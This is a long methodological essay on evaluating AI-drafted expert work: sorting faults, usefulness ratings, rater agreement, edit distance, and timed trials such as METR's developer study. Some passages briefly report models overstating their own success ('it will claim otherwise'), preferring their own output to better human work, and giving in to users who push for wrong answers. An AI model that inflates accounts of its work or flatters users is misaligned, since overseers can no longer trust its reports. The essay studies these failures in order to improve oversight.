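Some faults had a cause that editing could not remove. For example, clinicians corrected patients' names and pronouns. Guo and colleagues point out that most of these tools can't look up the patient's record, so they can't check a name that the hospital already has on file. When the same kind of fault keeps recurring for the same reason, changing the tool might save experts from fixing it in every draft.

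Edits can reveal classes of fault, but they are a poor way to count faults. Guo and colleagues had no audio of the consultations and didn't verify whether the drafts, or the clinicians' changes, were correct. Some edits probably reflect taste. The sample contained only edited notes, so it can't show how many drafts needed no change, and faults that clinicians missed produced no edits. The coders also disagreed about how to sort what they found. After several rounds of training with eleven labels, the eight coders reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.568, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means complete agreement. A team with less time should probably use fewer classes, have two people sort the same drafts separately, and discuss the cases where they differ.

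### When 65% is a failed task

Epoch AI's Automation Reports test models on whole pieces of work rather than single sentences or facts. Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe the October round in *The Epoch Brief*. Six models attempted 11 tasks from Epoch AI's own work: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and the design of research projects. Each model received about as much context as a new employee would, and had its own workspace and Google account. It had one attempt per task and no human help.

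Epoch staff graded the results by hand against a rubric of requirements that they would also apply to an employee's work. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over. The top-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. The best models did well on clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis, but worse when they had to design an informative experiment or interpret its results. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, struggled even with the well-defined tasks.

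In the November round, Hong found that no model met the employee standard on any task. Two Claude models did reach the level of a contractor in analysing a data centre. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of many benchmarks. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a reason not to let a model sort the faults in its own drafts.

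Hong and colleagues argue that 65% does not mean about two-thirds of the way to a finished task, because Epoch would have sent back or revised every one of these results if an employee had submitted it. The requirements that the models met may also have been the easy ones. For example, models could suggest promising research directions but were worse at turning them into experiments that someone could run.

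Another problem is that a rubric adds up items that may depend on each other. Two reports might each meet 13 of 20 requirements and so score 65%. In one, the seven failures are missing links, unclear labels and a wrong date, which an expert fixes in half an hour. In the other, the method is wrong, and six more items fail because of it. Some of the items this report passes are also worth little, such as a readable chart of unusable numbers. Graders should therefore mark the items whose failure would make others fail or lose their value, and report those separately.

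Tests that require the whole result to be good enough produce much lower figures. In the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, human judges found that Claude Fable 5's work matched or beat a paid professional's on 15.8% of projects. In *DAYJOB*, Surge AI's own test of 50 professional tax assignments, an attempt passes only if it meets 95% of the rubric. The strongest model passed on 10.8% of its attempts. These tasks differ from Epoch's, so the stricter grading can't explain the whole gap.

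Still, by Epoch's employee standard, the chance that a draft was right was zero for every task in the November round, so 65% would be the wrong value for that chance in the time formula. An expert who redid each faulty result from scratch would lose the time spent checking and gain nothing. Drafts like these can save time only if much of their content can be reused, and that depends on which requirements they failed.

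### The experiment that misread itself

The October round included GPT-6 Astra's pilot experiment, in which 22% of the runs ended without an answer because the token budget was too low. Besides this mistake in the method, the draft contained a mistake in interpretation, because it presented the blank answers as a finding.

Rereading the report would probably not have exposed either of them, since "the models failed on 22% of the runs" is a plausible result. A reviewer would have to open the runs and see that they had stopped at the limit, or ask what besides a lack of ability could leave an answer blank. The second check works for many kinds of analysis. For instance, a report on a stream might present a week of zero readings as a drought when the sensor had gone offline.

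The repair may take fairly little work if someone has kept the raw output. If the budget's only effect was to cut off long answers, the other 78% of the runs are still valid, and only the failed ones need repeating with a larger budget. Leaving out the failed runs instead could make the models look better than they are, because harder questions tend to need longer answers. The written conclusions need more work, because any recommendation that rests on the false finding has to be removed.

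Models may overstate success as well as failure. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked models to discover a new training technique that would match one published by human researchers. The best efforts achieved 15% of the human technique's gains, after experiments that cost thousands of dollars in computing time. The paper's subtitle is "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise". A busy expert is most likely to rely on the summary at the top of a draft, so it is worth checking the summary against the underlying numbers at least once.

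### A chart handed over, a graphic sent back

Once Claude Fable 5.1's charts were usually acceptable, Epoch partly handed over its basic charting task to AI and removed the task from the test. Removing tasks that models do well enough means the models' average score covers only the tasks that remain difficult.

The same model also did badly when it was given many examples of Epoch's style and asked to design a graphic. It included so much information that the graphic didn't communicate anything effectively, while an Epoch designer produced a clean, simple chart for the same assignment. Even if every number in the model's graphic were accurate, it would still have a framing fault, because nobody had decided what the reader should take away. Deleting labels one by one is a slow way to make that decision, and a designer would probably do better to keep the data and redraw the chart.

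Both tasks would fall under "making charts" in a job description. A manager who sorted faults only by that broad category might reject drafts that are good enough or accept ones that aren't, so the sample should separate routine charts from graphics that have to make a point.

An earlier experiment at Epoch shows that part of a draft can be worth keeping even when the analysis has to be redone. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) describes a researcher's attempt to have AI tools of early 2026 take over three of the researcher's own tasks. One was to rebuild a website that lets visitors change the settings of an economic model and see what happens to growth. Claude Code produced a working site that looked impressive at first, but many of its predictions differed vastly from those of the official version. The researcher could see this only because the official version was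 available for comparison. The equations behind every number on the site needed redoing, but the researcher thought the part that visitors see was not so bad.

### Hard cases

It is easy to classify a wrong date as a local error or a wrong method as a fundamental one. Some faults, often the most important ones, are harder to classify.

An omission can be quick to fix but almost impossible to notice. One expert who worked with Martin-Boyle and colleagues asked how researchers had tested an array of microphones before putting it into regular use. The system described a test in which only 8 of 185 microphones had needed replacing. The expert judged the answer "accurate but incomplete" because it left out the main early test, which had provided most of the lessons for improving the array. One added sentence would fix this, but only someone who already knew about the missing test, or went back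 to the papers, would know to add it.

Such an omission is a local error, since the rest of the answer can stay as it is. It is quick to correct but can still do harm. Suppose the same kind of omission occurs in a hundred culvert reports, takes two minutes to fix, and is noticed by the engineer one time in ten. She spends twenty minutes on corrections, and ninety reports go out with the gap. A manager who looked only at her correction time would rank this fault last. For each class of fault, the sorter should separately record how long the repair takes, how often an expert notices the fault without help, and how much harm it does if nobody notices.

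The experts' list of required points is the best defence here, but if the engineer doesn't know that the stream flooded a farm in 1987, she won't put the flood on her list. Having two people write their lists separately will catch some gaps like this, and checking a few old reports that left out something important may catch others.

Small errors can also add up. In Epoch's February experiment, the researcher asked Claude Opus 4.5 to write a newsletter article from survey results, and gave it two rounds of feedback with about forty comments. The revision added the missing graphs and links, but it introduced new problems and still contained many inaccuracies and unexplained terms. Each fault was small, but there were so many that the researcher preferred to rewrite the article from scratch. Assessing the faults one at a time would have wrongly favored repairing the draft, because each new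 round of comments takes time to write and the result needs checking again. It makes sense to set a limit before starting, such as one round of corrections or a third of the time a fresh version would take, and to stop repairing at that point.

The last difficulty is a draft that is unacceptable as a whole even though each part is acceptable. Simon and Siebert found that individually reasonable objectives can form a poor set. Checking them one at a time won't reveal this. Suppose a model proposes four objectives for the new road crossing: the pipe must carry the fifty-year flood, fish must be able to pass, traffic must keep moving during construction, and the cost must stay within the budget. The engineer could approve each in a minute. But the old pipe was so small that it held back floodwater, which protected a row of houses downstream. A larger pipe will send that water on to the houses,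 and none of the four objectives covers that risk.

To find this fault, she has to ask who could be worse off even if the project met all its objectives. Adding a fifth objective might repair it. But if protecting the houses conflicts with carrying the flood under the road, she will have to reconsider the size of the pipe and perhaps the whole design.

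## Asking experts how useful the analysis was

Sorting the faults in a draft shows what an expert has to repair, but not whether the draft helped, because a draft can save hours of work despite its faults, or have no faults and still be too general to use. The easiest way to find out is to ask the expert for a *usefulness rating*, a score on a fixed scale for how much the draft helped, or would help, with the real task.

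Suppose the road authority asks its engineers "How useful was the AI report?" and has them answer with one to five stars. One engineer gives four stars because the report reads well. Another gives four because it was better than starting from scratch, although she had to replace the calculation. The average of their ratings is hard to interpret because they rated different things.

### A form with separate questions

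The authority would learn more from a short form that each engineer fills in as soon as she has finished a culvert report.

| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| How correct was the draft before you changed it? | Ready to sign / needed small repairs / had a fundamental error / can't tell |
| Compared with writing this report yourself from the same files, how much did the draft help? | From −2 (hindered a lot) to +2 (helped a lot) |
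| Compared with the same alternative, how much time did it save or cost? | Minutes |
| Did it raise anything relevant that you would have left out? | Yes (what?) / no |
| For another culvert like this one, would you rather start from such a draft or alone? | Draft / alone / no preference |
| What did you keep, what did you change, and what was missing? | Free text |

Experts should be asked about correctness and usefulness separately, because an analysis can score higher than another on one and lower on the other. In *Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization*, Lozano, Ihara and colleagues (2026) had ten specialists each write a short research summary on one clinical question. Three models summarised the research on the same ten questions. The specialists then scored one another's and the models' summaries from 1 to 10 without knowing who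 had written which. On correctness, the specialists' summaries (9.14) and those of Anthropic's Sonnet (9.12) scored almost the same. On usefulness, the specialists scored 8.14 and Sonnet 7.34, a gap just small enough that it could be due to chance. Llama 3.1 scored higher than GPT-4o on correctness (8.56 to 8.16) but lower on usefulness (6.12 to 6.60), so a hospital choosing between those two would have picked a different model depending on which question it asked. The models wrote these summaries in early 2025, so the scores are weak evidence about current models.

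It also helps to ask experts what they will do in response to the analysis. In *GOODPOINT* (Mun, Jung and colleagues, 2026), thirteen researchers judged AI comments on their own papers. They agreed with 72% of the best model's comments but intended to act on only 57%. They rated the same comments an average of 4.42 out of 5 for specificity and 3.40 for helpfulness. Apparently, they found many of the comments correct and specific but not worth acting on.

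The form includes a comparison because "useful" means little without one. An engineer who normally adapts last year's report should judge the draft against that method, since comparing it with starting from a blank page would make it seem more useful than it is.

The task should also be real. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies to patients, most of which used simulated or de-identified messages. Raters often judged the AI replies to be as good as the clinicians' or better, but someone rating a reply in a test doesn't have to send it to a patient and answer for it. In live pilots, clinicians seldom used the drafts, had to edit nearly all those they did use, and did not consistently save time.

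Asking experts whether they would rather have started alone can reveal reluctance that the other questions miss. In *LLM-Generated Lay-Language Protocols for Molecular Tumor Board Patients*, clinicians rated AI drafts of letters to cancer patients and thought most needed only low to moderate editing effort. Yet more of their answers were classed as unwilling to recommend the drafts to colleagues than as keen to. An engineer may similarly find an AI draft easy to fix but still prefer to write the first version herself, because then she knows where every number came from.

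### Four eye doctors and their 186 ratings

Arens, Ngo and colleagues (2025), in *Streamlining Ophthalmic Documentation With Anonymized, Fine-Tuned Language Models*, did separate the questions. They worked at the university eye hospital in Freiburg, where each medical letter ends with an epicrisis, a summary of the patient's history, diagnosis and findings. They trained an older OpenAI model, Curie, on about 60,000 of the hospital's letters and had it write summaries for past cases. Four physicians with one to twenty years of experience then rated how much they agreed with four statements about each summary.

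The published table is easy to misread because its percentages are calculated down the columns. For example, 38 answers to the statement that a summary was useful were "completely agree". The table shows this as 15%, because the four statements together received 254 "completely agree" answers. As a share of the 185 answers about usefulness, it is 21%. Here are the same counts by row.

| Statement | Disagree | Partly agree | Mostly agree | Completely agree | Mostly or completely agree |
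|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formally correct | 12 | 8 | 48 | 118 | 166 of 186 (89%) |
| Medically correct | 32 | 48 | 63 | 43 | 106 of 186 (57%) |
| Useful | 33 | 47 | 67 | 38 | 105 of 185 (57%) |
| Advantage in time | 30 | 44 | 57 | 55 | 112 of 186 (60%) |

Usefulness and medical correctness received almost the same number of favourable answers, but Arens and colleagues don't report which answers went together, so we can't tell whether the physicians found the correct summaries useful and the others useless. All 105 favourable answers on usefulness may have been for summaries that the same physician thought medically correct. But those 105 could also include all 80 ratings in which the physician did not mostly agree that the summary was medically correct.

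If each row covers the same 186 ratings, then in at least six of them the rater credited the summary with saving time but did not mostly agree that it was medically correct, because 112 is six more than 106. By the same reasoning, in at least 60 ratings, nearly a third, the rater found the form right but had reservations about the medical content.

"Advantage in time" is an opinion too, but Arens and colleagues also timed the physicians as they corrected 69 summaries. Correcting one took 54 seconds on average. They estimated that writing one by hand would take 110 seconds, by dividing the length of the original summary by the physician's typing speed. This estimate leaves out the time spent thinking about what to write, so it understates the saving. But it also assumes that the physician would have typed 501 characters, although the corrected summaries averaged only 352. Typing 352 characters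 at the same speed would take about 77 seconds, so more than half of the apparent saving comes from the shorter text.

A separate test at the hospital shows the limits of asking a single question. Physicians gave 769 summaries one score each, from "disturbing" to "excellent". Half of the scores were "helpful" or "excellent", and a quarter were "disturbing". The mean was 1.08, where 1 stood for neutral, which suggests a lukewarm reception, but few of the scores were lukewarm. (The mean also counts 30 missing answers as 0, one step below neutral.) The scores don't show whether the 194 "disturbing" summaries were dangerous or just badly phrased.

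### How many raters a draft needs

A score depends on the expert who gives it as well as on the draft. Researchers often express this as an intraclass correlation, roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the things rated. A value of 1 means that the raters don't add any noise. *Instrument-Anchored LLM Judges Transfer Expert Counseling-Quality Ratings Across Three German Corpora* (2026) gives an example in which four experts scored the helpfulness of the same 24 school-counselling sessions. The value for one expert's score was 0.53, and for the average of all four it was 0.82. A standard formula links the two:

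reliability of the average = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

where k is the number of raters and r the reliability of one. Four raters at 0.53 give 2.12 / 2.59, which is 0.82.

Adding raters won't fix a vague question, though. In *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026), sixteen experts rated AI-written management advice, and the average correlation between pairs of experts was 0.158. If that is the reliability of one rater, a team would need 22 raters to reach a reliability of 0.8. The team would do better to rewrite the question or find out whether the experts want different things from the advice.

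A high rate of agreement can be misleading. Suppose one engineer approves all of a hundred drafts and another approves 87. They agree on 87% of the drafts, but Cohen's kappa is exactly zero. This is reasonable, because the first engineer's approvals contain no information about which drafts are worse. Mun and colleagues had the same result when two of them labelled old reviewer comments as valid or not. They agreed on 87% of the labels, with a kappa of zero. Almost all the comments had the same label, so high agreement was likely by chance alone.

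Something similar may explain why emergency-care experts in *The Potential Role of Large Language Models in Assisting Patients* approved of 65% to 79% of AI answers, depending on which quality they were rating, while the intraclass correlations were around zero. Either the raters had very different standards or the answers were too alike for anyone to rank. A high approval rate doesn't show which, so a report on usefulness ratings should give both the raw percentage agreement and a chance-corrected figure.

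"Most experts agreed" is a weak claim when there are only three experts, because at least two of them will always give the same answer to a yes-or-no question. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), at least two of three experts gave the same answer to 92% of multiple-choice questions about research papers, but a chance-corrected measure of their agreement was only 0.34.

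An average can also hide the most important ratings. In *Automated Brief Hospital Course Summarization in Cardiac Surgery*, fifteen heart surgeons gave AI summaries a mean correctness rating of 3.56, above the 3 that the researchers considered acceptable. But 35 of the 150 ratings were a 1 or a 2. Someone should reread every summary that received such a low rating, even from only one surgeon, because that surgeon may have been the only one to notice a fault.

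All this makes rating time-consuming. Lozano and colleagues' specialists spent over 120 hours on 200 ratings, more than half an hour each. The road authority could have four engineers rate the same twenty drafts, measure how closely they agree, and use the result to decide how many raters the remaining drafts need.

### Hiding the author

People may judge a text differently when they know a machine wrote it. *LLM or Human?* (2026) cites an experiment in which people rated identical texts far more favourably when labelled "Human" than when labelled "AI". But *Know Your Author* (2026) tried the same with short stories and found no reliable difference. Nobody has a good way to predict which result culvert reports would produce, so it is safer to mix human and model drafts and remove the labels, as GDPval did. *Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Model Counseling for Continuous Glucose Monitoring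 in Diabetes* used this design with six senior diabetes clinicians, who rated 144 AI answers and 144 written by clinicians.

Removing the label may not stop experts from recognising which summaries are human. Lozano and colleagues asked their specialists to pick the human summary out of each set of four, and the specialists were right 64% of the time, against 25% by chance. Typing errors revealed some of the human summaries, and one model called its own answer a systematic review. However, guesses about the author are an imperfect test of blinding. *Beauty Is Human* (2026), which concerns AI-made art, warns that people's ratings and their guesses about the source are linked whichever they give first. A specialist may credit a summary to a colleague because they like it.

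An engineer who asked a model for a draft knows where it came from. Her answers about how much it helped are still useful, but a colleague who doesn't know which reports began as model drafts can better judge the finished work.

### Collecting and coding comments

Experts' comments can show why they liked the drafts they scored highly. The largest set of comments here comes from *Pairing Expert Critique with LLM-Driven Refinement* (Ling, Admassu and Rosenthal, 2026). In a first round, 107 finance professionals made 1,042 evaluations of AI answers to 101 questions about listed companies. For each evaluation, they compared three models' answers side by side and chose the best for content, for format and overall. They then wrote what they liked about the best answer and what would improve it, and said whether the question resembled their own work.

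Ling and colleagues read the comments repeatedly and grouped the points that kept coming up.

| What participants liked | Share of evaluations | What they wanted improved | Share of evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth of information | 38% | Section headers | 20% |
| Clarity and brevity | 30% | More summaries or tables | 18% |
| Summary and comparison | 16% | Sources | 13% |
| | | Less length | 6% |

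None of these themes concerns wrong figures, but the participants had hardly any chance to find them. They took 20 to 30 minutes over ten evaluations, or two to three minutes each, and the three answers in each evaluation totalled almost 1,500 words on average. Few people can read that much in three minutes, let alone look up a profit margin. Ling and colleagues also deliberately recruited people who regularly read or write such briefs, without requiring them to be specialists in accounting or valuation. They acknowledge that the side-by-side layout may draw attention to structure and away from content. The comments are therefore good evidence of what makes a brief pleasant to use, but they provide almost no evidence of whether its content is correct.

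To code comments like these, someone reads a few dozen and writes a short list of labels, each with a definition and an example. Two people then apply the labels separately, as when sorting faults, and rewrite any label they understood differently. Long comments need splitting before they are labelled, because one sentence may praise a table and doubt a number in it. Lozano and colleagues coded phrase by phrase, with two headache specialists reviewing the comments. Each coded phrase should stay linked to its draft and score, so the team can look up what people wrote about the drafts they rated highly.

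A model can do the sorting much faster, but its results need checking against what the experts wrote. When Ling and colleagues tried this, the model often listed comparisons with competitors as something experts expected, even where none of them had asked for them.

Across this round and a larger second one, nearly a third of the suggestions for improvement were blank or had at most five words. A blank could mean that the answer was perfect or that the participant was tired. Asking a more specific question, such as "What would you have to change before sending this to a client?", with a box to tick for "nothing", would distinguish the two.

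Experts' comments can change how a score should be interpreted. When Ling and colleagues asked about T-Mobile US's profit margins, all nine participants preferred an answer with a neat table. One said a rival answer seemed less reliable because it used approximations. But "about 12%" may represent the source more accurately than a figure with two decimal places, and the vote alone would not have shown that this participant was judging reliability by precision. One of Lozano and colleagues' specialists complained that they had wanted "an APPROACH and not therapy". Every statement in that summary may have been correct, so deducting points for each error would miss the problem with its framing. Another specialist thought a GPT-4o summary was perhaps more useful than one written by a colleague, because it gave dosing ranges.

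Ling and colleagues later ran a blind follow-up in which 100 other professionals rated answers from 1 to 10 and said how much more work their favourite needed. Higher scores went with less remaining work, but only loosely (correlation −0.33). A score is therefore a poor guide to how long an expert will spend on corrections, so it makes sense to ask about that directly. Participants also gave higher scores when a question resembled their own work. The best-rated version scored 7.48 when it did and 6.97 when it didn't, so a panel's average depends partly on how well its members match the task.

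### Useful in spite of its errors

A wrong draft can still help an expert if it reminds her of something. Mircea, Gevrek and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Stakeholder Requirements Expression with LLM Revisions*, asked 26 software students and professionals to write down five things they would want from a new programming environment. GPT-4o then rewrote each wish, using some background about the person, and the participants compared the 130 revisions with their own words. Their ratings had a firm basis for comparison because everyone had already done the task alone.

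The typical revision was rated "better" on readability, clarity, reasoning and closeness to what the person had meant. In 43% of the evaluations, participants reported that the revision raised something they considered important but hadn't mentioned. In 35%, they reported that it helped them understand their own wish.

Participants also reported factual or logical errors in seven of the 130 revisions, or 5%. The ten more experienced participants reported six of these errors in their 50 revisions, while the sixteen less experienced ones reported one in their 80. If the revisions were equally faulty in both groups, the less experienced participants missed eight or nine errors. But the experienced participants may have written more complicated wishes, which would be easier to get wrong. The 5% includes only errors that participants noticed, so the true rate could be higher.

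In their free comments, participants complained nine times that a revision had lost or shifted the meaning. The question about errors did not capture this problem, because a revised wish can be free of factual errors and still differ from what the person wished for.

Mircea and colleagues don't report whether the faulty revisions were also among those that brought up forgotten details, but a revision could do both. A culvert draft with the wrong pipe diameter might still remind the engineer that the stream flooded in 1987. Teaching assistants in *AI Assistance for Discretionary Work* (2026) similarly used AI-drafted feedback on students' work as a second look at their own marking. For 3.9% of the submissions, they reported that they would have given a lower grade after seeing the draft. The form asks about omissions separately because a draft can help an expert catch them even when its analysis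 is wrong. A team that finds most of the benefit is in catching omissions could have the expert write first and show her the model's version afterwards, though this would save her less time or none.

### What light editing shows

Instead of asking experts, some organisations measure how much people change the AI's output. Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026) has the best recent figures on this, from a July 2026 survey of 1,106 employed US adults. The polling company Ipsos (2026) drew the sample from a panel that it recruits at random. Workers answered questions about ten common tasks, such as analysing data and reading work documents.

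Workers reported saving time on 37% of tasks when AI helped with part of the task, and on 53% when it did most or all of the work. In both cases, about one in six AI-assisted tasks took longer than before. Workers used 66% of the outputs with minor edits or none, though only 6% with no edits. They substantially reworked or mostly redid 5%.

Epoch AI found no consistent relationship between the amount of editing and the time saved, and cautions that the amount of editing isn't a direct measure of quality, so the 66% shouldn't be read as the share of outputs that were right. One reason is that some faults leave nothing to edit. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) makes this point about legal drafts, where a lawyer can check a quotation by looking it up, but can find a missing precedent only by doing the research again. Fundamental errors can also take only a tiny edit to correct, as with the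 engineer's runoff value.

Editing also depends heavily on the editor. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, some physicians changed an average of 1.9% of the words in their AI-drafted notes, and others up to 69.3%. Differences between specialties explain part of this range, and physicians' habits probably do too. Not every edit corrects a mistake. The thirty clinicians interviewed for *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* also changed drafts to reduce their legal risk and to satisfy billing rules. So a lightly edited draft may be good, or its editor may not have looked closely. Having a second expert check a random sample of the lightly edited drafts is the surest way to find out.

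### Why ratings tend to flatter

Several biases affect usefulness ratings, and most of them raise the scores. Polish is probably the strongest, because an expert notices good form within seconds but may need an hour to find a bad assumption. The Freiburg physicians' 89% for form and 57% for medical content show that the two can differ widely when experts know the case. Raters who don't have time to check may judge the content by the form. Giving them the source files and two or three facts to verify before they score the draft would make this less likely.

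Novelty can raise or lower experts' ratings. A new tool may impress people for a few weeks, until they learn which mistakes it keeps making, or they may dislike it until they learn how to give it instructions. The authority should therefore ask the same engineers to fill in the same form again after two or three months and compare their answers.

People may rate a model highly because it is agreeable. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) told one version of a chatbot to put accuracy before agreement. When a simulated user kept pushing for wrong answers, this version ended up right on 82% of the questions, against 60% for the same model without special instructions. Yet people who discussed politics with the more accurate version found it less respectful and less trustworthy. These people were members of the public, and the study measured accuracy and approval on different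 tasks. Still, an engineer may give a draft a lower rating because it correctly tells her that her survey is out of date.

Raters can also inflate their ratings to please whoever is asking. Mircea and colleagues' participants knew the study was about AI and answered with a moderator present. The researchers acknowledge that this may have raised some ratings and made sceptics harsher. An engineer whose manager bought the tool has a stronger reason to rate it generously. Anonymous forms help, as does having engineers return them to someone other than that manager.

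The last bias comes from who answers. Mircea and colleagues recruited people who were easy to reach, and Ling and colleagues used paid volunteers. Even a random sample can't fully remove this bias. In the Epoch AI and Ipsos survey, only 469 of the 1,103 respondents reported using AI at least partly for work, and only people who use AI for a task can report whether it saves them time. A worker who tried it, lost time and went back to doing the task by hand isn't counted in the one in six. An authority that wants to know whether its drafts help should also send the form to the engineers who have stopped opening them.

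## Measuring time, editing effort and quality

On a usefulness form, the engineer has to estimate how many minutes a draft saved her. She can only guess, because she never wrote that report without the draft. To find out, the road authority has to time reports written with and without drafts, and have someone else judge the finished versions. Software could also record how much she changes, but the amount of editing is a poor guide to both her effort and the draft's quality.

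### What translators count

Translators have been correcting machine output for decades, and they call it post-editing. In *Repairing Texts* (2001), Hans Krings divided the effort into three kinds. Temporal effort is how long the job takes. Technical effort is the physical editing, such as deleting, inserting and moving words. Cognitive effort is the thinking it takes to notice a fault and decide what to do about it. Researchers can time the job and log keystrokes with software, but they have to infer cognitive effort from signs such as pauses.

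The usual measure of technical effort is *edit distance*, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn the draft into the final version. Suppose a German pump manual says "Sie müssen den Deckel nicht schließen", meaning that the lid may stay open. A machine translates this as "You must not close the lid", and the translator changes "must" to "need". The edit distance is one word, or 17% of the six-word sentence.

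The next sentence reads "Before starting the pump, check the oil level." The translator prefers "Check the oil level before starting the pump." Ignoring capitals and punctuation, the edit distance is now 8, because four words have to go from the front and four have to come back at the end. That is 100% of the sentence, for a change that leaves the meaning as it was. (Some versions of the measure count moving a phrase as a single edit.)

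The one-word edit probably took more thought than the eight-word one, because the translator had to go back to the German, notice that the English forbids something the German only says is not required, and perhaps look at a diagram of the pump. Edit distance also compares only the first and last versions, so it is zero if she spends several minutes trying three other wordings and then returns to the machine's.

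Edit counts leave out the time between bursts of typing, but keystroke logs give a rough idea of how long that is. Da Silva, Hazra and colleagues (2026), in *Process-Oriented Evaluation of AI-Assisted Scientific Writing*, analysed 869 sessions in which people revised abstracts of computer science papers. The median burst of typing lasted 16 seconds, and the median pause before a burst lasted 34 seconds. An editor may be reading, thinking or distracted during a pause, so pause time is an imprecise measure of thought.

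How much people edit also depends on who they think wrote the text. *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (Hazra, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports the randomised trial that produced the 869 sessions. Experts edited abstracts written by researchers or by a model, and only some were told which they had. Those who weren't told made more edits to the human-written abstracts, apparently because the model's seemed more readable, while those who were told edited both kinds by similar amounts. Da Silva and colleagues found that editors with at least a master's degree restructured an abstract less, and replaced words and phrases more, when they knew a model had written it. An organisation that judges drafts by edit distance may therefore be measuring its experts' opinion of AI.

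Post-editing tends to save translators time. In DivEMT, a 2022 experiment, Gabriele Sarti and colleagues had 18 professional translators translate the same English documents into six languages, sometimes from scratch and sometimes by correcting a machine translation. Post-editing was consistently faster, though the gain varied widely with the language and the translation system. But translation is unusually well suited to correction, because the translator can compare the draft with the original sentence by sentence. An engineer checking a culvert report has no original to compare it with, and has to find other evidence of any errors.

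### Sixteen developers who felt faster

Software developers are in a position more like the engineer's, and the best-known trial of experts working with AI studied them. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports the trial, which METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, ran in early 2025 with 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for five years on average. The developers listed 246 real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI for each task. When allowed AI, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, so the result can't be used to predict what current models do.

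The developers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, but they took 19% longer when they could use it, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. After the trial, they still believed that AI had made them 20% faster. On a task that takes two hours without AI, they would have taken about 143 minutes and believed they had taken 96. Economists and machine learning experts also wrongly predicted that AI would save time, by 39% and 38% respectively.

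In the raw averages, tasks with AI took 34% longer, but chance had given the AI group slightly harder tasks. Because the developers had made their forecasts before the coin flip, Becker and colleagues could use them to adjust for difficulty, which reduced the figure to 19%.

They then examined 20 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five. The developers were over-optimistic about AI. They also knew their projects well, and slowed down more on the tasks they knew best. The projects were large and old, averaging over a million lines of code, and the AI lacked the unwritten knowledge of how things were done there. Finally, the AI's output was unreliable. The developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code.

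Screen recordings show where some of the extra time went. Developers spent 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output and another 4% waiting for it. On the two-hour task, that would be about 13 minutes and 6 minutes, which together nearly match the extra 23. These can't be the whole explanation, because the developers also spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up. Prompting the AI and slightly more idle time took up part of that saved time. Becker and colleagues warn against relying on any one of these causes, since the trial was too small to separate them.

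The extra time apparently did little or nothing to improve the code. The quality of the finished work looked similar whether or not the developers could use AI, and they spent about as long on changes that reviewers asked for. They wrote 47% more lines of code per hour of forecast work when they could use AI, so some tasks may have grown.

The interval of 2% to 39% reflects only chance variation within this trial, and other developers on other projects might get quite different results. *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study*, a reanalysis, assumed that the effect varies between settings as much as effects in medical and economic trials do. Under that assumption, a repeat of the trial could show anything from 55% less time to 193% more, and the probability of a slowdown is between 66% and 79%. These figures seem a fairer summary of a trial with 16 people than "AI slows developers down".

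The gap between felt and measured speed is harder to dismiss, because it doesn't depend on whether AI helps on average. Some of the developers said working with AI took less effort, and it is easy to mistake easier work for faster work. An engineer who estimates "minutes saved" on a usefulness form could make the same mistake.

### One working day, three answers

People may also mean different things by "faster". In a survey of 349 technical workers in early 2026, METR (2026) asked both how much faster AI made them and how much more valuable their work had become. The median estimate was 3 times for speed and 1.4 to 2 times for value, depending on how the question about value was worded. METR's own staff, who know about the earlier trial, gave the lowest estimates of value of any group.

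A note on task choice, also by METR (2026), gives one reason why AI can speed up work by more than it raises the work's value. In its example, a software engineer spends half of an eight-hour day writing documents, which take an hour each, and half writing code changes, which take five hours each. AI then cuts the time for a code change to one hour but doesn't speed up documents, and the engineer still splits the day evenly.

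| | Documents | Code changes | Hours without AI | Hours with AI | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The old day's work | 4 | 0.8 | 8 | 4.8 | 1.67× |
| The new day's work | 4 | 4 | 24 | 8 | 3× |

An engineer who bases the estimate on today's tasks will report a threefold speed-up, because the same tasks would have taken 24 hours without AI. But without AI, nobody would have asked for four code changes a day. If value is the square root of documents times code changes, as METR assumes for the illustration, the day's work is worth about 2.2 times as much as before. The drainage engineer could overstate the benefit in the same way if the model lets her add a glossy appendix to each report. The appendix would have taken her a day by hand, so she would count a large time saving, even though the road authority may not want the appendix.

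This makes it risky to estimate the unaided baseline from work that people chose to do with AI. METR (2026) tried this with 5,305 transcripts of its technical staff using the coding agent Claude Code. A language model estimated how long each task would have taken an experienced engineer alone. Comparing these estimates with the time people actually spent gave time savings factors of 1.5 to 13 for the seven staff members. The METR researcher who did the analysis believes the true gain is substantially lower and treats the figures as a soft upper bound.

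### When nobody wants the unaided half

METR began a second randomised trial in August 2025, with newer tools and more people. The trial had 57 developers and over 800 tasks, but in February 2026 Becker, Rush and colleagues reported in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that they no longer trusted its results.

| Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
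|---|---|---|
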